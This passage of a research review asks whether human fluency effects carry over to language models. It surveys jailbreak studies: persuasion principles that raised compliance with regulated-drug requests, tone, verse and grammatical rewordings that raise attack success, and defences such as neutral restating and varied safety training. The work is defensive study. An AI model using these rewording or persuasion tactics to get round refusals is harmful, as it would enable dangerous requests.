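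Two other possible explanations for the original result don't require the rhyming version to be easier to understand. People may take beauty as a sign of truth, which McGlone and Tofighbakhsh call the Keats heuristic after the poet's line "Beauty is truth, truth beauty". Rhyme may also make a saying sound like a traditional proverb, and so like something generations of people have found to be true.

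Later work partly supports the effect. Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues (2022) found that people also judged statements more accurate when they had a chiastic structure, which repeats words or ideas in reverse order, as Keats's line does. Filkuková and Klempe (2013), however, found that rhyme in advertising slogans made no significant difference to credibility when their questions focused on the slogans' content. The effect may therefore be strongest when people have little reason to examine what a saying claims.

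### Is verse easier to process than prose?

Rhyme and metre may make the sound of a sentence easier to process but its meaning harder to understand. Winfried Menninghaus and colleagues tested this in *Rhetorical features facilitate prosodic processing while handicapping ease of semantic comprehension* (2015). They compared proverbs that had rhyme, metre and artful brevity with versions that lacked one or more of these features.

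The features made the proverbs harder to understand but raised ratings of their beauty and succinctness, which the researchers treated as signs that the sound was easier to process. These ratings measure ease only indirectly, because a sentence can be beautiful for other reasons. The loss of comprehension is easier to interpret, since a poet who needs a rhyme may have to use an unusual word or word order, and a very short proverb leaves the reader to fill in what is missing.

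The features also affected which version people chose when they wanted to persuade someone. People preferred the proverb with all three features, but they chose versions with only one or two less often than plain ones. Adding a rhyme to a sentence therefore doesn't necessarily make it more persuasive, and may well make it less so.

Hayes, Chemelski and Palmer (1982) compared nursery rhymes with prose passages and found that preschoolers remembered less of a story when it rhymed. The sound may have distracted them from the events.

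Verse can be easy to process in one way and hard in another, even for human readers. A nursery rhyme may be easy to recite and understand, whereas an obscure sonnet may be pleasant to recite but very hard to follow. If ease of understanding makes people more trusting, the sonnet should make them less trusting.

### Names that are hard to pronounce

Some of the best-known evidence on caution comes from *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky* (Song and Schwarz, 2009). Song and Schwarz asked students to imagine reading food labels and to rate how harmful each additive was, from 1 (very safe) to 7 (very harmful). Five of the invented additives had names that were fairly easy to pronounce, such as Magnalroxate, and five had difficult names, such as Hnegripitrom.

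In a third experiment, students saw only the names of amusement-park rides. Some rated how likely each ride was to make them sick, and others rated how exciting it would be. If easy names create a pleasant feeling, they should make a ride seem both safer and more exciting. If difficult names make a ride seem unfamiliar, they should raise ratings of both sickness and excitement. The table shows the average ratings.

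| Experiment | Students | Easy names | Difficult names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from additives, first test | 20 | 3.70 | 4.12 |
| Harm from additives, second test | 15 | 3.68 | 4.76 |
| Risk of sickness on a ride | About half of 35 | 3.02 | 4.35 |
| Excitement of a ride | About half of 35 | 3.06 | 4.04 |

Both ratings of the rides went up, which supports the unfamiliarity explanation. In the second additive test, students also rated the additives with difficult names as newer, and this partly explained the difference in perceived harm.

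The experiments had only 70 participants in total, but the small number of names is a more serious weakness. With five names of each kind, some other feature of those names could have produced the whole effect, and adding participants would not have revealed it.

In seven studies, most of which also appear in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky*, Štěpán Bahník tested whether people judge things with easily pronounced names to be less harmful. The effect replicated with the original additive names but not with new ones. In the fifth study, 572 people rated a random selection from the ten original names and 50 new ones, imagining that they belonged to medicines or poisons. For the original names, harm ratings fell by 0.48 points for each one-point increase in ease of pronunciation on a five-point scale. For the new names, they fell by 0.11 points, which was not significantly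 different from zero.

The sixth study, with 186 Czech participants, tested food additives again and found the same pattern. Neither study alone showed a significant difference between the old and new names, but the two combined did. The new names that were hard to pronounce still seemed newer to participants, so the difficulty did affect their judgements, but it didn't make the additives seem more dangerous.

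In the original study of rides, the three difficult names, such as Heammawihio, were all longer than the three easy ones, such as Chunta. When Bahník tested 206 names on 950 people, the longest names scored about 0.7 points higher for risk or excitement than the shortest, and pronunciation made no difference once he took length into account. Difficult pronunciation was therefore probably not the cause of the original effect, but ease of reading could still explain it, because long names also take more effort to read.

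Bahník also looked for cases where ease might signal danger. People said they expected a serial killer or a poison with a familiar name to be more dangerous than one with an unfamiliar name, presumably because notorious things become well known. They expected a medicine or a tourist destination with a familiar name to be less dangerous. In one early study, people did rate easy names as more dangerous in some categories, but the later studies did not confirm this. People's stated beliefs about what ease signals are evidently a poor guide to how it affects their ratings.

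### Easy text and moral judgement

The most relevant finding for harmful requests would be that people condemn wrongdoing less when a description of it is easy to read. Laham, Alter and Goodwin (2009) reported something close to this in *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer*. Participants read short descriptions of moral violations in fonts that were easy or difficult to read. The blog post *The Deceptiveness of Sin* (2009) quotes the six violations, which include a punch in a bar, a family that eats its dead dog, and a teacher who burns the Australian flag in class.

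Participants read a description of a violation that was unexpectedly easier or harder to read than the descriptions before it. They rated the violation as less wrong when the text was easier. This finding is about a change in ease, so it doesn't show that easy text in general makes wrongdoing seem less wrong. It also doesn't show whether sudden ease made people more lenient or sudden difficulty made them harsher. The difference in ease came from the legibility of the font, not the style of the writing.

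Nadarevic and Kroneisen (2020), in *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer?*, tried to replicate the finding in five studies with 694 participants. They varied the text's background, font and spacing between words, and included breaches of convention as well as moral violations. They did not find the effect in any of the studies, but how people felt about an act strongly affected how wrong they judged it to be.

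Grolleau, Mzoughi and Wright (2022), in *Fluency and the perceived ethicality of corporate social (ir)responsibility*, found in three experiments that people judged corporate misconduct less unethical when its description was hard to read. The researchers argue that difficult text makes people think more carefully, which weakens their first emotional reaction and leads them to weigh the consequences. The effect appeared only among people who tend towards moral relativism, and it did not appear for companies' good deeds.

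One can explain either result. Easy text might produce a pleasant feeling that makes an act seem less bad, or difficult text might encourage a calmer judgement. But an explanation that fits both results can't predict which will occur, and the failed replications suggest that often neither does. Grolleau and colleagues also studied only one type of act and one type of reader, which makes their result more likely to depend on details of their experiments.

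Repetition may influence moral judgement more dependably than legibility does. *True and Moral by Repetition* cites earlier work in which repetition changed people's moral judgements of facts and events. In one experiment, people condemned wrongdoing less after reading about it several times, each time from a different news source. A likely reason is that the news becomes less shocking. That would fit Nadarevic and Kroneisen's finding about emotion, and it wouldn't require the reports to become easier to read.

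### Does difficulty make people think harder?

If easy text makes people less careful, difficult text might make them more careful. Alter and colleagues (2007) reported four experiments in support of this idea. In three, participants read material in a faint or awkward font, and in the fourth they furrowed their brows while they worked. In all four, the difficulty seemed to make people rely less on intuition, and in one it improved their performance on logic problems.

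The best-known experiment used three questions whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the reader has to work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100. Many people answer 100 minutes, but the correct answer is five. Among 40 students, 90% of those who read the questions in a clear font got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those given a hard-to-read font.

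This result did not replicate. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled the original experiment with 16 replication attempts and found that the font had no effect on how many problems people solved. They also found no benefit when they analysed different ability levels and experimental settings separately. The hard-to-read fonts did make people slightly slower.

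Supporters of the idea can reply that careful thought doesn't always produce the right answer. Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley made this concession in 2013, according to Grolleau and colleagues. The reply is fair for hard problems but less convincing here, because these questions mostly require noticing that the obvious answer is wrong. The extra time isn't good evidence of deeper thought either, since people take longer to read text that is hard to make out.

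Part of the confusion may come from treating two kinds of ease as one. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (2013), a reply by Thompson and colleagues to Alter's group, distinguishes the ease of reading a problem from the ease with which an answer comes to mind. It argues that the two affect reasoning differently. In the widget question, for example, a faint font makes the problem harder to read, but "100 minutes" still comes to mind as soon as the reader has made out the words.

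### Long words and jargon

Formal or technical language may impress readers, but it can also make a text harder to process. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) tested which effect is stronger. In the first experiment, he replaced many of the words in graduate school application essays with longer ones from a thesaurus. Readers judged the writers of the more complicated versions to be less intelligent.

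A thesaurus often supplies a word that doesn't quite fit, so readers may have been reacting to bad writing rather than long words. Oppenheimer partly answered this objection by comparing two published translations of a passage by Descartes, and by simplifying the language of a dissertation summary. In both cases, readers again thought less of the writer of the more complicated text. A hard-to-read font had a similar effect, which suggests that difficulty in reading was itself part of the reason.

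The last experiment supports the attribution account. When the print was faint because the printer was visibly low on toner, readers overcorrected for the difficulty and judged the author more intelligent than readers of the clear print did.

These experiments concern needlessly long words, so they don't show that jargon always counts against a writer. How easy technical language is to read depends on how well the reader knows the field. A cardiologist probably finds "myocardial infarction" as easy to read as "heart attack", and may find it more precise. Readers may also defer to technical language for reasons unrelated to ease, such as respect for expertise.

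### How strong is the evidence?

The findings about risk and wrongdoing, which bear most directly on caution, are among the weakest. In the table, "robust" means that an effect has held up across many studies, "mixed" means that there is real support for it but also an important gap or conflicting result, and "weak" means that larger or better-designed studies have mostly failed to find it.

| Finding | Grade | Main reason |
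|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements seem truer | Robust | The effect remains after correction for small-study bias |
| Rhyming sayings seem more accurate | Mixed | The effect shrinks when people attend to the content |
| Needlessly long words make an author seem less intelligent | Mixed | The experiments agree, but they come from one paper |
| Statements in clear print seem truer | Weak | The original effect was tiny, and two recent studies found none |
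| Things with hard-to-pronounce names seem riskier | Weak | The effect doesn't extend to new names |
| Wrongdoing seems less wrong in easy-to-read text | Weak | Five replications failed, and other experiments found the reverse |
| Hard-to-read text improves reasoning | Weak | The pooled data show no benefit |

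## Which human fluency effects plausibly carry over to language models?

The tendency to rate repeated claims as truer is the only human fluency effect that has clearly appeared in experiments on language models, and only in some of them. Models used as judges also tend to score predictable text higher than people do, which looks like a preference for easy reading. But no published experiment seems to show that predictable wording makes a model less likely to refuse a harmful request.

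### What would count as carrying over?

The usual explanation of fluency effects in people relies on a feeling of ease, which has no known counterpart in a language model. A standard model passes every token through the same layers, so it does roughly the same amount of computation per token for a nursery rhyme as for a tax code.

A model could still behave as people do for other reasons. It learns from text written by people who find repeated claims convincing, so it may judge those claims the same way. It may also have learned a real pattern in its training data, such as accurate statements appearing more often than false ones. We can't tell from the rating alone which explanation is right.

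The reason a model shows a fluency effect matters for safety. If a general signal of ease influenced all of a model's judgements, making almost any harmful request easier to read should reduce refusals. If the model only imitates people, the effect should appear only where its training text shows people behaving that way, and presumably few texts show someone agreeing to a dangerous request because it was elegantly phrased.

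Human quirks in processing language don't automatically carry over to language models. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) tested four models on flawed sentences that people tend to accept, and none consistently showed the human pattern. The models are old, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that models process language as people do.

### Perplexity as the nearest counterpart of ease

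The closest measurable counterpart of ease is perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. According to surprisal theory, which *Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like* (2021) describes as widely adopted, readers find a word harder to process the less predictable it is from the words before it. Perplexity averages that unpredictability over a whole text.

For a sentence of four words, counting each word as one token, the general formula reduces to

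$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4}\right)^{1/4}.$$

Suppose a model gives the words of "The cat sat down" probabilities of 0.1, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5. Their product is 0.0001, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 10,000, which is 10. If "regally" replaces "down" and has a probability of 0.00005, the perplexity rises to 100.

Perplexity is only a rough measure of a prompt's readability and fluency, though the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) treats it as a measure of both. One unusual word can multiply a sentence's perplexity by ten, but hardly anyone would find the sentence ten times as hard to read.

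### Do judge models prefer predictable text?

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, compared GPT-4's ratings of news summaries with those of human experts. Their data had 16 machine-written summaries for each of 100 articles. The table shows the average perplexity of the summaries given each coherence rating, and of the articles they summarised.

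| Coherence rating | Summaries, rated by GPT-4 | Summaries, rated by experts | Articles, rated by GPT-4 | Articles, rated by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

The summaries that GPT-4 rated highly were much more predictable than those it rated poorly. The difference was small for the experts' ratings, so summary quality doesn't fully explain GPT-4's preference. GPT-4 also gave higher marks to summaries of predictable articles, while the experts did not, although an article's wording is a poor guide to the quality of its summary. One weakness is that the researchers had to calculate perplexity, the measure of predictability, with an older OpenAI model because GPT-4's own probabilities weren't available.

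Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used predictability to explain why judge models favour their own answers. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. GPT-4 as judge agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

The researchers then calculated perplexity for six open models acting as judges. Four of them favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For most of the six, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself, which suggests that models favour their own answers because those answers are familiar. But the researchers couldn't obtain GPT-4's perplexity, so they couldn't test this explanation on the model with the strongest bias.

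Later work suggests that predictability is only part of the reason:

- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked at the quarter of answers that each judge found most predictable. Even there, judges favoured their own answers on a coding benchmark, with a ratio of 1.48 where 1 means no bias. On a health benchmark the ratio was only 1.03.
- *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined judges comparing answers in different languages. The correlation between perplexity and preference was only −0.3 to −0.4, which would account for about 9% to 16% of the variation. A bias towards English remained when the difference in perplexity was the same.
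- *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that the usual measure of self-preference confuses bias with quality, since a model may rate its own answers highly because they are better. Wataoka and colleagues reduced this problem by using human choices as the standard.

Judge models also respond to how smoothly an argument reads. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) inserted factual statements into the reasoning accompanying answers, and almost all the judge models then accepted fewer answers as correct. The paper attributes this to the loss of fluency, but a stray fact in the middle of an argument is also a fair reason to doubt whoever wrote it.

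There is good evidence that some judge models tend to give higher marks to more predictable text. But marking a summary is a very different task from deciding whether to help with a harmful request.

### Predictable text and accuracy

Predictability also affects how well models perform. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks where the probability of the answer shouldn't matter, such as decoding a simple cipher. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but 13% when it was an unlikely one. When reversing a list of words, it was correct 97% of the time for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones.

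The probability of the input mattered less than the probability of the output. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences in a cipher, it succeeded with 21% of likely sentences and 11% of unlikely ones. The larger effect in models concerns what they write, whereas human fluency effects concern what a person reads.

Training a model to reason reduced this sensitivity but didn't remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 in a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, and found that its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

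These results could even suggest that familiarity makes a model less lenient, the opposite of its effect on people. If familiar text helps a model get things right, the model may more easily recognise a familiar harmful request as harmful and refuse it more reliably.

### Do models refuse predictable requests less often?

No study appears to have tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from an attack paper, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), which found that a prompt's perplexity poorly predicted whether the prompt would fail, except when perplexity was above 100.

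The indirect evidence leans against an explanation based on ease. Typing errors make a request less predictable, but they hardly changed how often models refused in SORRY-Bench or in the tests by David and colleagues. Verse may even weaken refusal because it is unpredictable, which is the opposite of what that explanation implies. Queiroz argues that a poem's improbable words move the request into a region where refusal is weak.

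Verse and typing errors change more than a prompt's predictability, so neither can show whether predictability itself affects refusals. To test this directly, researchers could write many versions of each harmful request, keeping the meaning, length and trigger words the same. They would calculate each version's perplexity on an open model, then count refusals over repeated attempts.

### The human findings one by one

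The table rates how likely each human finding is to carry over to language models. "Unlikely" means that the human effect is doubtful or that evidence from models suggests the opposite.

| Human finding | Experiment on models? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements seem truer | Yes | Supported in some models |
| Rhyming sayings seem more accurate | None known | Plausible but untested |
| Things with difficult names seem riskier | None known | Unlikely |
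| Wrongdoing seems less wrong in easy text | None known | Unlikely |
| Difficulty makes people think longer | Yes, for difficult problems | Supported for reasoning models |
| Difficult wording improves reasoning | Yes | Unlikely |
| Difficult wording makes people more cautious | None known | Plausible but untested |

#### Repetition and truth

*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) was the first study to look for the illusory truth effect in a model. It tested text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that is no longer available, and found that the model rated statements as truer when it had seen them before.

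Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, repeated the test on four newer models, using 100 statements and 336,000 ratings. Each model played a social media user and saw five short feeds, with one statement appearing in all five. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment. The table shows the average rating for repeated statements minus the average for new ones.

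| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Gemma comes closest to the human effect, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its other ratings. Qwen's importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings, which looks more like a general preference for familiar things. Llama's truth ratings hardly rose, and GPT-5 nano's didn't change significantly.

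Even the result for Gemma doesn't show that ease was the cause. The model was told to act as a social media user, which encourages it to imitate people. It could also comment on the repeated post or share it, and those reactions were still in the conversation when it gave its ratings, so it may just have been consistent with them. The particular mix of posts also explained about as much of the variation in ratings (25%) as the statements did (24%).

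All four models are small, so larger ones may behave differently. Earlier research that Bouleimen and colleagues cite found that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 lost little accuracy when users repeatedly gave them false information, while Llama 2 13B quickly became less accurate.

Repetition in the training data may matter more than repetition in a conversation. *CogBias* (2026) cites research suggesting that models can be very confident about false statements that appeared often in their training data. Such repetition is closer to human long-term memory, but the research concerns factual claims, not willingness to help.

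#### Rhyme and truth

Language models are unlikely to process rhyme as easily as people do. *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026) tested language models on identifying rhymes in poems in seven languages. In every language, the models did worse than a much simpler program built for the task, probably because they have no representation of how words sound.

A model could still have learned that rhyming sayings tend to be proverbs and that people treat proverbs as wise. Rhyme could therefore plausibly raise the model's truth ratings, but through this association rather than through pleasant sound. Researchers would need to test this with newly written sayings, because a model may already know the rhyming version of an old one.

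#### Risk and wrongdoing

Many of the human experiments changed the font or colour of a text. These changes have no equivalent for a model that receives text as tokens, because the same words produce the same tokens in any font or colour. They might affect a model that reads a photograph of a page, but most jailbreak studies use typed text.

Names that are hard to pronounce would be easier to test, because an invented name can have a high perplexity. But the effect of such names on people's perception of risk didn't extend to new names, so there may be no effect to carry over. The original names would also make a poor test, because a model may have been trained on published papers that discuss them as examples of names that sound risky.

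In SORRY-Bench, all eight models complied more when requests used technical terms, which is evidence against the idea that difficult words make models more cautious.

No experiment seems to show that models judge wrongdoing more leniently when the description is easy to read. The effect failed to replicate in people, so there is little reason to expect it in models. Repetition affects people's moral judgements more dependably, so its effect might be more likely to carry over to models, but nobody appears to have tested this.

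#### Difficulty and deliberation

A model that reasons before it answers can put more effort into hard material by writing more reasoning tokens. McCoy and colleagues found that o1 wrote more of them when the correct answer was improbable, in all four tasks they tested. When forming acronyms, it used far more tokens on an unusual version of the task than on the common one, although it got almost everything right in both.

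Sentences that slow people down can also lengthen a model's reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found this for garden-path sentences, such as "The old man the boats", which readers tend to misread at first. But DeepSeek-R1 often wrote around 1,000 tokens, and sometimes about 3,000, even about control sentences without this difficulty. The researchers therefore doubt that its reasoning closely resembles human thought.

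Two studies from 2026 compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people took to answer. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, OpenAI's gpt-oss models tended to write longer reasoning for harder arithmetic problems at low, medium and high reasoning effort settings. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* found that gpt-oss-120b wrote longer reasoning for questions that took people longer, even after controlling for the length of the question.

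These studies mostly varied how hard the problem was. Bad wording seems less useful. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added typing errors and filler phrases that left the meaning intact, and found that they disrupted the models' reasoning. So clumsy wording probably doesn't help a model reason better, just as hard-to-read fonts didn't help people.

Longer reasoning isn't necessarily more careful. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models often reason longer before wrong answers than before right ones, and they tend to reason too long about simple problems and too little about complex ones.

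Whether reasoning stops a model from taking shortcuts depends on the model. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models with questions about sentences with many nested clauses. On the hardest ones, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from about 17% to 60%. Reasoning helped Claude most when the sentence described something implausible, which suggests that Claude relied less on guessing what was likely. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on plausible sentences.

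Reasoning seems to affect refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) generated several chains of reasoning for each prompt, then several answers from each chain. Fixing the reasoning cut the variation in the answers' harmfulness by about half in two of the four models, and almost entirely in a third. Whether these models help or refuse is apparently often settled by the time they finish reasoning.

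A request in difficult verse might therefore make a model reason longer, work out what the user wants and refuse. It might equally make the model spend its reasoning on interpreting the poem. To find out, researchers would have to record reasoning length and refusals for plain and stylised versions of the same harmful requests. No study appears to have done this.

### The persuasion experiments as a precedent

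*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, shows how researchers can test whether an effect seen in people also occurs in models. Its experiments used seven principles of persuasion from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. The principles include authority (people defer to experts), commitment (people act consistently with what they have already agreed to) and unity (people favour members of their own group).

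For each principle, the researchers wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context. They used these to ask GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied with 33.3% of the control prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones. When they added more insults and drugs, the average increase fell to about 28 percentage points.

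In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter version on three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked only about regulated substances, and chose six that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. In 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. These rates include partial help, such as naming ingredients without giving quantities.

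The table compares compliance with the drug requests in the two studies, first for the control prompts and then for the persuasive ones.

| Principle | GPT-4o mini, 2025 | Three reasoning models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 4.7% → 95.2% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | 0.7% → 100.0% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | 99.9% → 99.6% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | 85.4% → 92.3% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | 47.9% → 77.0% | 54% → 63% |
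| Social proof | 1.0% → 17.5% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | 29.6% → 54.2% | 23% → 45% |
| All seven | 38.5% → 76.5% | 35.3% → 51.3% |

The average effect of persuasion on drug requests fell from 38 points in 2025 to 16 in the later study. The researchers suggest the earlier effect was larger partly because an insult is an easier request. But in 2025 persuasion had almost the same effect on the drug request as on the insult, so the insult can't explain the fall. The 2025 drug, a local anaesthetic, may still have been an easier request than the substances in the later study.

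Authority and commitment account for most of the fall in the average effect. For the other five principles, the average effect was 15 points in 2025 and 13 in 2026. The comparison is rough because the prompts changed and because compliance in the 2025 liking test was already too high for liking to raise it. Still, the newer models may not have become much more resistant to persuasion in general.

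Some effects are much larger than the averages. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, reports that one appeal to unity raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%.

In 2025, GPT-4o mini's rate of compliance with control prompts about the same drug ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%, depending on the supposedly neutral text around the request. An experiment on style could easily mistake a difference like this for an effect of style.

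Newer models sometimes recognise persuasion tactics. In Dolan (2026), *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, Meincke and Shapiro say that compliance drops sharply when a model detects a tactic, so they had to make their prompts subtler. This resembles how people discount a feeling of ease once they notice its source. But a model may also have learned from its safety training that obvious manipulation often accompanies harmful requests.

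The precedent has limits, because persuasion adds something to a request, such as a relationship or an apparent reason to help, whereas fluency changes only how easy the request is to take in. The researchers think models probably learned to respond to persuasion from human text and human feedback, but they aren't certain. According to a remark made to Dolan, telling a model that a survey of people favoured an action made it more likely to comply, but citing a survey of AIs had no effect, which fits that explanation. Training text is full of people following other people's example, but it probably contains far fewer cases of people dropping an objection because a request was easy to read.

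## What makes refusals depend less on style, and what does it cost?

Restating requests in neutral prose and adding more kinds of wording to safety training have both sharply reduced harmful answers to reworded requests. There is much less evidence on training a model to reason about a safety policy or on checking its answers with a separate classifier. The main risk with all four defences is that models will refuse more harmless requests, though well-chosen training examples can reduce this risk.

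Models can clearly be made to handle most harmful requests safely even when the style changes. Anthropic's models gave unsafe answers to 5% of the verse requests from Bisconti and colleagues and 17% of the humanities-style requests from Galisai and colleagues, while several other providers' models exceeded 60% on each. The figures don't show how Anthropic achieved this. They also don't show what drawbacks it had, because neither study measured how often the same models refuse harmless poems or scholarship.

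### Restating the request

In this defence, a second model rewrites the request in neutral wording and the main model answers the new version. If the main model starts refusing again, something the rewriting removed must have been weakening its refusals.

Panda and Rai tested neutral rewording on 16 models in 2025. GPT-4.1 rewrote harmful requests in eleven tones, such as fearful, curious and polite, and then reworded those versions neutrally. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for three public sets of requests, averaged over the models.

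| Set | Original | Rewritten in a tone | Restated neutrally |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 4.9% | 28.8% | 7.6% |
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 36.1% | 11.0% |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 48.7% | 5.7% |

The middle column appears to count a request as a success if any of the eleven tones worked, since no single tone worked more than 14% of the time.

On HarmBench, restating the requests neutrally removed almost the whole increase in attack success rate (ASR). Panda and Rai take this as evidence that style caused the increase. But a rewrite in a fearful tone can also supply a situation or a reason for asking, and a neutral restatement would remove those too. On JailbreakHub, restating must have removed more than tone, because the ASR fell far below its original level. Those prompts are jailbreaks collected from the internet, so GPT-4.1 probably stripped out the original jailbreak text or softened the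 requests when restating them.

Restating could also remove useful warning signs. Zhang and colleagues deleted short phrases, some of which hinted at secrecy, from 57 harmless prompts that models had refused. Refusals fell by 4 to 50 points, depending on the model. That helps users with harmless requests, but restating a harmful request neutrally might remove the same kind of phrase.

When a request is hidden in a poem, the second model has to work out what the request is before restating it. Greater skill in verse would therefore strengthen this defence, which complicates the idea that skill weakens safety. Panda and Rai tested tones, not verse, so it is unclear how well restating would work on poems.

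Some methods go further and change what the user is asking for. The method in *SHARD* (2026) rewrites a problematic request into a safer one that keeps the user's underlying need. This may protect people, but it can't show whether style caused the original failure, because the request itself has changed.

Panda and Rai used only harmful requests, so they didn't measure the drawbacks for other users. A poet who wants comments on a sonnet would get poor ones from a model that sees only a summary of it. A developer could avoid this by using the restated version to decide whether to refuse and the original to write the answer.

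### Reasoning about a safety policy

Developers can also train a model to compare each request with a written policy before it answers. The studies of verse, humanities styles and fan fiction don't compare versions of one model with and without this training, so they can't show whether the training helps with unusual styles. Comparing reasoning models with other models doesn't isolate the effect of this training, because the models usually also differ in size, age and much of their other training.

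OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, with the same architecture and the same amount of safety training. One was trained mainly to refuse, and the other to give the most helpful answer that was still safe. A fair test of whether policy reasoning makes refusals depend less on style would use a similar pair of models that differed only in that reasoning, and would test both in several registers.

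### Checking the answer

A separate classifier can check each answer before the user sees it. This could work well against disguised requests, because the answer may set out the harmful steps plainly even when a poem hides the purpose of the request. It would reveal little about why the model answered, since the classifier acts only after the model has failed to refuse.

Luo and colleagues recommend checks on the output, but the two defences they tested act on the prompt. One adds a safety reminder, and the other takes a majority vote over ten slightly altered copies of the request. The reminder cut the attack success rate from 73% to 34% for fan fiction and from 28% to 8% for older fixed templates. The vote cut the same rates to 48% and 13%. Both defences were therefore proportionally less effective against the attack that used register.

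Judge models do much the same job as an output classifier, so their errors roughly indicate how well a classifier would work. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge answers from five other models. Its verdicts on harm agreed closely with a human reader's in English (kappa of 0.92), Chinese (0.82) and a mixture of the two (0.81).

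Literary and rhetorical answers may be harder to judge. HarmBench's own judge missed three times as many harmful answers when another model had retold them as stories. Panda and Rai compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with human labels on 400 answers and found that the model wrongly passed 6% of them, typically ones that used rhetorical framing or subtle persuasion. An output classifier would therefore probably need training examples in verse and fiction too. Without them, it could miss harmful answers in those styles, much as a model can miss harmful requests in them.

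### Training on more kinds of wording

The clearest evidence about the cause comes from changing the safety training itself, which the SafeStyle experiments did for styles of answer and *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) did for the grammar of the request.

They put 100 harmful requests into eight grammatical forms and gave them to 16 open models, counting a success if any of ten attempts worked. The conditional form had the highest success rate on every model, 15 to 71 percentage points above commands. Allowing ten attempts inflates these gaps. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, the gap was 60 points with ten attempts and 24 with one.

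Changing a request's grammar alters it much less than rewriting it as verse, so obscure meaning is an unlikely explanation. A simple classifier reading the models' internal activity distinguished harmful from harmless requests about equally well in every grammatical form, with around 70% accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that a hypothetical question sounds less serious to the models than a command.

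The researchers suspected that the training data was the cause. In three public collections used to train open models, 59% to 87% of the prompts ended with a command. The researchers then trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B in three ways, two of which used data containing 1% safety examples. The table shows the resulting attack success rates.

| Form of request | No safety examples | Safety examples as commands | Safety examples in varied forms |
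|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Noun phrase | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Question, present tense | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Question, past tense | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Question, future tense | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Question, passive voice | 76% | 49% | 13% |
| Average | 66% | 41% | 12% |

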